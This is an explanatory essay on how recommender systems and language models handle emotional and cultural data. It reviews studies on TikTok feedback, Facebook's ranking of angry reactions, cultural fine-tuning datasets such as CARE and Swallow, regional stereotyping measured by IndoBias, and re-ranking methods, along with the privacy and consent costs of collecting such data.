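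A song's mood can also differ from the feeling it produces. In *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions*, Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026) asked 124,394 people in 189 countries how short excerpts made them feel. For Western pop songs, differences between people in the same country explained 12 times as much of the variation in valence as differences between countries did, and 10 times as much of the variation in arousal. For songs from mostly small-scale societies, the ratios were 33 and 27.

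The study probably understates cultural differences, because it was in English and attracted volunteers who were curious about an online music quiz. The songs from small-scale societies included lullabies and dances but no mourning songs. Even so, the ratios are large enough that a music service would probably learn more about someone's feelings from the person than from their country. A cheerful song that a couple danced to at their wedding can become unbearable to one of them after the other dies, and a label on the song can't record that change.

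### Missing data or the wrong objective?

An experiment on TikTok shows how much a little explicit feedback can help. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an account to receive cooking videos, copied its history to new accounts and then made the copies behave differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for those that skipped it. For copies that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested", it made up 4.75%, about the same as for accounts with no history. Since these copies also watched the videos, watching time alone could not have shown the system their lack of interest.

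The button is hard to find, however, because users must open the share menu or press and hold the video. Its effect also doesn't always last. In a longer experiment on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts used the button for 200 videos and then started watching the topic again. The topic returned in five of 15 runs. That is reasonable if people have changed their minds, but someone who can't look away would produce the same log.

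Facebook's handling of angry reactions is evidence that a recommender's objective matters as well as its data. Facebook had data on emotion, but its ranking used the data to increase engagement. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, the company's researchers found that the ranking favoured posts with emoji reactions, especially angry ones. Such posts kept people engaged but were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material.

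Platforms can also improve a feed by changing its ranking rule, without asking people how they feel. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, with one designed to play down extreme users. The second feed contained less divisive material and people enjoyed the platform more, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the redesign didn't harm people's experience.

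The app in the earlier example would need a new objective and new data. It could rank clips by

score = predicted seconds − 30 × predicted chance that she would rather not have seen the clip

If the chance of regret is 80% for the hospital clip and 5% for a comedy clip, their scores are 32 − 24 = 8 and 15 − 1.5 = 13.5, so the app ranks the comedy first. Designers choose the penalty of 30 when they set the app's objective, but the app can't estimate the chances without data on what people regret watching. Without the penalty, the app would use even a perfect record of her feelings only to predict how long she would watch.

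### Should companies collect data about feelings?

Many people would not want a company to have such a record. Some of Milton and colleagues' participants worried that their feeds revealed their mental health to anyone who saw the screen. Others believed that searching for symptoms on other sites had affected what they were shown. A company that knew about a stillbirth could stop advertising prams to the parents, but it could also advertise something else to them while they were easy to persuade. Facebook's use of angry reactions suggests that good intentions are not enough to prevent misuse.

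The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition, but its definition probably excludes most recommenders. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes them as high-risk and generally requires those who use them to inform the people concerned. These rules would cover a music app that inferred sadness from a listener's voice, but probably not one that inferred it from skipped songs.

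The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, when significant harm is likely, but it does not list grief among these vulnerabilities. Its preamble raises doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures.

Asking people what they want to avoid is less intrusive than inferring how they feel. Someone can turn off baby advertisements without explaining why, and the company doesn't have to guess. But few people use such controls or answer surveys, which Milli and colleagues give as one reason platforms still rely mainly on engagement.

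## Does adding more diverse data fix the problem?

More diverse data sometimes helps. Further training on Japanese text raised three small models' scores on Japanese culture by 1 to 3 points out of 10, but six models built for India matched Indian values and practices no better than global models did. Training on one group's answers can also make a model worse at representing another group.

### Selecting cultural texts or labelling them

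After auditing cultural content in training data, Sahu and colleagues ran two experiments on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English requests from Dolci, the post-training dataset they had audited, into 66 other languages, which gave them about 3.1 million samples.

In one experiment, the researchers further trained a finished version of Tiny Aya on only the 15% of samples tagged as cultural. In the other, they trained the base version, which had not yet had post-training, on all the samples with labels attached. A request for a formal email to a boss in Korea, for example, would carry labels for its subject, task, language, country and type of culture. The labels also appeared at the start of the answer, so the model learned to produce them itself. The researchers randomly removed many labels from the requests because real users wouldn't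 supply any. They trained another copy of the base model on the same samples without labels for comparison.

| Test (% correct) | Finished model | After more training on cultural texts | Base model trained on all texts | Same texts with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manners (NormAd) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
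| General knowledge | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |

Selecting the cultural texts raised the manners score by 0.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 5. Labelling all the texts raised the manners score by 8 points and the score on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, by 6, but lowered the everyday knowledge score by 1. On these figures, labelling helped more than selection.

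However, the 8-point gain is the best of four results for manners, and comes from questions in several languages that the models answered directly, without reasoning first. On English questions answered directly, labelling gained 2.8 points. When the models reasoned before answering, labelling lowered the score by almost 4 points on both the multilingual and the English questions. Averaged over all four results, labelling gained 0.8 points and selecting cultural texts gained 1.3, so the ranking of the two methods reverses. Labels may not have helped models that reasoned because writing "Korea" and "workplace email" before answering already does some of what reasoning would do.

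The labels also covered subject, task and language, so cultural labels alone may not explain the gains. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the labelled model still scored 20 points below the finished model on stereotypes.

Neither experiment added missing data. The cultural samples were probably about 7,000 English requests, each repeated in up to 67 languages. Translating a question about Thanksgiving into Amharic teaches a model nothing about Ethiopian holidays. The results are weak evidence about what would happen if developers collected new text from Ethiopia.

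### Data written for the purpose

Recruiting native speakers doesn't guarantee cultural data unless someone asks them for it. Aya is a large collection of requests and answers that volunteers wrote in their own languages. In the earlier audit, a language model tagged 68% of it as cultural. But when Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) checked three languages by hand in *CARE*, they kept only 27% of the Chinese entries, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. The discarded entries included general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

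CultureBank, an English collection based on people's own accounts of cultural experiences, covers each culture thinly. Guo and colleagues got only 60 usable questions about Chinese culture, 61 about Arab culture and 50 about Japanese culture from CultureBank and three similar English resources combined. Even so, Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with purpose-made cultural data than with texts selected from a general dataset.

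Guo and colleagues built their own dataset, also called CARE, partly to cover knowledge that people rarely write down because everyone around them shares it. They asked students living abroad to look for online posts about "culture shock" and write questions based on them. The dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and native speakers rated about 31,700 answers for cultural fit.

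The researchers then trained four small models to prefer the best-rated answer to each question over the worst-rated one. GPT-4o scored the trained models from 1 to 10 by comparing their answers with human reference answers. Its scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.93.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
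| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already have some knowledge of a culture and does little for those without it. Mistral, which started low and gained little, fits this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low and gained the most.

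Some of the improvement had little to do with culture. The researchers also trained the models on translated parts of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In Arabic, this raised the four models' scores by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.45 for CARE, so most of the Arabic gain might have come from any decent preference data. In Chinese, the general data raised scores by only 0.08 and CARE by 0.48, which is much better evidence that cultural data helps.

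The gains mostly carried over to questions from BLEnD and Include, an exam-style test, but not to the Arabic part of Include. Those questions were new to the models but covered the same cultures. There is little sign that data about one culture can replace data about another. Training Llama only on questions about foreign cultures lowered its scores on Chinese and Arab culture, while an equal mix of local and foreign questions gave the best scores.

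Adding local text had a much larger effect than adding preference data. The Swallow project continued pretraining existing models on Japanese text, then instruction-tuned them in Japanese. The table shows scores on Japanese culture with and without this extra training.

| Model | Original | With CARE | With Japanese text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
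| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

With both, the small Llama model slightly outscored a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which got 5.82. This is some of the best evidence that adding data can work. Part of the gain may come from a better command of Japanese, because the questions were in Japanese. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 8.27 without CARE, although it was judging its own answers.

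None of these tests measured replies to someone in distress, but a developer could adapt CARE's method by asking native speakers to rate several models' messages to a bereaved person.

### Models built for one region

The Japanese result doesn't hold for every regional model. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with global ones, using nationally representative surveys and questions about Indian culture. The Indian models were no closer than the global ones to Indian values or practices, and were sometimes further away. Changing the prompt helped little. According to *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), that study also showed that regional fine-tuning can damage cultural knowledge a model already has.

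*Fluent but Foreign* attributes the failure to local datasets that were too small or translated from other languages, and calls for original regional text. Swallow's success is consistent with that explanation. The tests also differ. CARE mostly measures how well a model answers questions about a culture, while the Indian evaluation also covered people's values. A model could learn from Indian web pages how families arrange a marriage and still not answer survey questions the way most Indians do.

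Better language skills don't reliably bring a model closer to its users' values either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people about subjects such as work, family and religion. They then checked the share of imagined people in favour against real survey results. Google's Gemma models with better language skills matched the speakers' values more closely, but among OpenAI's models this was true only in English.

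The study covers few models, and the countries it compares have fairly similar values, so differences in fit are hard to detect. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that the consistency of a model's answers was a better predictor of its match with people than its language skills, so some of the apparent cultural mismatch may be noise.

### When new data makes things worse

*IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether regional models absorb regional stereotypes. The researchers wrote 544 pairs of sentences that differ only in a key word or phrase. In one pair, for example, one sentence calls Sundanese people friendly and the other calls them stiff. Native speakers confirmed that each pair reflected a stereotype Indonesians would recognise. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model with no preference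 would score 50%.

Three models adapted to the region showed more stereotyping than the general models they were built from when tested in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar. The average increase was 2.9 points for Komodo, 2.0 for SeaLLM and 6.1 for Sailor2.

A low score in a local language may just mean that a model doesn't understand the language. In Sundanese, the model Sailor2 was built on scored 49.6%, about what guessing would give, while Sailor2 scored 58.1%. That increase could come from learning Sundanese well enough to recognise stereotypes in it. But the score also rose from 62.0% to 69.5% in Indonesian, where the original model clearly understood the sentences well enough to prefer the stereotypes. Regional training seems to have strengthened that preference.

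Hanif and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on different mixes of text, which is better evidence of cause. A model trained on web pages preferred the stereotype 58.5% of the time in Indonesian, compared with 55.5% for Wikipedia and 54.6% for news. Adding Javanese and Sundanese text raised stereotyping in almost every comparison, although the mix with the most local-language text lowered it in Indonesian. Developers can therefore limit the harm through their choice of sources, but Wikipedia and news contain few of the everyday conversations a chatbot needs to learn from.

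Fixing a model's answers for one group can also make them worse for another. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, on survey answers from the five American groups whose views it matched worst. They left out every question about religion, then tested the model on how important God is in people's lives, on a scale of 1 to 10.

The mismatch for those five groups fell by 16.8%. But for Chinese groups it rose by 50.2% on average, because the training made Bielik give higher answers for almost everyone. Americans average 6.7 on this question and Chinese respondents 2.8. Slovaks average 6.4, close to the Americans, so their match improved by 10.4% even though they weren't in the training data. Before training, Bielik's five worst matches were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people.

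Training a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese answers increased the mismatch even for its target groups, by 13.9%. Both results rest on a single survey question. The average change across the groups that neither model was trained on was not statistically significant, so a company checking only that average would have missed the damage to the Chinese groups.

### Changing the recommender

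A recommender can give more weight to small groups without collecting more data about them. Calibrated re-ranking does this after the system has scored its candidates, by choosing a list whose mix is closer to the user's past choices. A simple version scores each possible list as

list score = total relevance − *λ* × |local share of list − local share of past listening|

where *λ* sets how much the mix matters. Suppose 40% of a listener's past plays were local. The system predicts relevance scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 for its best five foreign tracks, and 0.80 and 0.70 for its best two local ones.

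| List of five | Total relevance | Local share | Score if *λ* = 0.5 | Score if *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No local tracks | 4.30 | 0% | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| One local track | 4.28 | 20% | **4.18** | 4.08 |
| Two local tracks | 4.14 | 40% | 4.14 | **4.14** |

Re-ranking with *λ* at 1 raises the number of local tracks in the listener's list from zero to two and lowers the list's predicted relevance by just under 4%. The actual loss of relevance could be smaller, because a system with little local data may underrate local tracks. It could also be larger if she wanted a break from local music. Re-ranking also depends on country labels, which are missing for many songs.

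Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Recommendation Biases via Group-Alignment and Global-Uniformity in Representation Learning*, warn that re-ranking to promote rare items can reduce accuracy for popular ones. They instead change each item's representation, the set of numbers a system learns to describe it. Rare items have few plays to learn from, so the method makes the overall pattern of their representations more like that of popular items. They report less bias and somewhat better accuracy, but they studied popularity bias, not cultural bias.

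In *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, Moradi, Neophytou and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to countries. Their system describes each film or track by its similarity to a set of learned reference points. In the standard version, these points cluster around American items, so a Japanese film may have few good reference points. The researchers spread the points out and made each item use only its nearest ones. Before the change, the items closest to the reference points for the Japanese animation *Princess Mononoke* were *The Lion King*, *Pokémon*, *Aladdin*, *Small Soldiers* and *Toy Story 2*. Afterwards, two Japanese films, *Akira* and *Perfect Blue*, replaced some of the American ones.

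The effect on rankings was small. In lists of 100 tracks from Last.fm, music from underrepresented countries moved up from an average position of 51.1 to 49.6. Films from such countries moved from 48.7 to 47.0. Accuracy, measured by how often an item the user had chosen appeared in the top ten, rose from 58.1% to 60.0% for music and was almost unchanged for films. The rarest tracks, which aren't necessarily from underrepresented countries, gained far more, moving from 29.0 to 18.0.

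Moradi and colleagues excluded the countries with the least data and didn't measure local share. Dutch tracks could rise in everyone's rankings without Dutch listeners hearing more of them. For each country, a useful trial would report each listener's local share alongside the accuracy of the recommendations.

Fuller descriptions of items can sometimes replace a missing log. In *Music Similarity Learning in Sparse Latin Scenarios*, dos Santos, Cler and Goussevskaia (2026) used Amazon product information and reviews to predict which albums had the same reviewers. A model trained without Latin music scored 0.477 out of 1 for its top-ten rankings of Latin albums, and one trained on Latin music scored 0.480. The two scores come from different sets of album pairs, but they suggest that what a system learns about one kind of music can transfer to another. The method still needs someone to describe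 or review the Latin albums.

### Alternatives to more training data

The easiest alternative is to tell the model where the user lives. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise an earlier study in which naming a nationality brought later GPT models' answers closer to survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries. It didn't help for the rest, and in tests of emotion it made almost no difference on average. A country name doesn't indicate the user's religion, region or family, and it may lead the model to rely on stereotypes.

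Retrieval lets a model look up documents before it answers. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from 11 language groups. It found that retrieval gave limited and uneven gains on rare cultural facts, even though retrieval should suit obscure facts such as the opening hours of a regional museum.

Retrieval may work even worse for social norms. Guo and colleagues searched Google for each CARE question and scored the best of the top ten pages. For questions about Chinese social norms, the best pages averaged 2.7 out of 10, although local people knew the answers to 96% of those questions. GPT-4o scored 8.7 without searching. A search can only find norms that someone has written down, though the pages might still have helped a model that combined them with its own knowledge.

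Giving a model longer to think doesn't reliably make up for missing knowledge either, according to *CultureScope* (2025), which tested knowledge of Spanish and Chinese culture.

A chatbot can ask the user for information that no training dataset contains. If it is shown a street of white lanterns, it could ask what the occasion is before suggesting a message to the family who live there. The answer would keep it from offering congratulations at a funeral or condolences at a wedding. But it won't ask unless it has learned that white lanterns can mean either. A chatbot that asks questions therefore needs less cultural data, but it still needs some.

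### What collecting the data costs

Small teams often speak for very large populations. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people did most of the selecting and rating for CARE. Other native speakers who rated a sample of the answers largely agreed with them, but two people can't represent everyone from Morocco to Iraq. Students who have lived abroad are good at noticing what people in their own culture take for granted, but they are likely to be richer and more urban than most people at home.

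Sorting data by country can make a local habit look like a national one. Guo and colleagues found a statement in an existing dataset that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish. A model trained on many such statements could become more confident about "Chinese culture" while being wrong about more Chinese people. Recording the region and how many local people agree with each statement would help, but it would make each example more expensive to collect.

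Another risk is that people can use lists of stereotypes to produce insults as well as to detect bias. Hanif and colleagues plan to release IndoBias only to people who accept rules on its use. In their published results, they hid the names of government institutions and presidential candidates but left the names of ethnic groups visible. Readers can therefore see that a model rated the Korowai, a marginalised people in Papua, below the Javanese, which exposes the model's bias but also repeats the slur.

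Pay and control are harder to settle. Volunteers wrote Aya, and its licence lets companies use it in commercial products without paying the volunteers. Paying contributors would be fairer and might attract people who can't afford to volunteer, but it could encourage contributors to write quickly and invent customs. *Fluent but Foreign* recommends designing evaluations with the communities concerned. This would give those communities some say over what counts as a good answer, but not over who uses their data.

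Consent is hardest to get for the emotional data that chatbots lack. A real condolence message names someone who has died and describes a family's grief, so the writer's permission may not be enough. Invented messages avoid this problem but may leave out what mourners really say. Contributors also need to know that if they later withdraw a message, deleting it from the dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.
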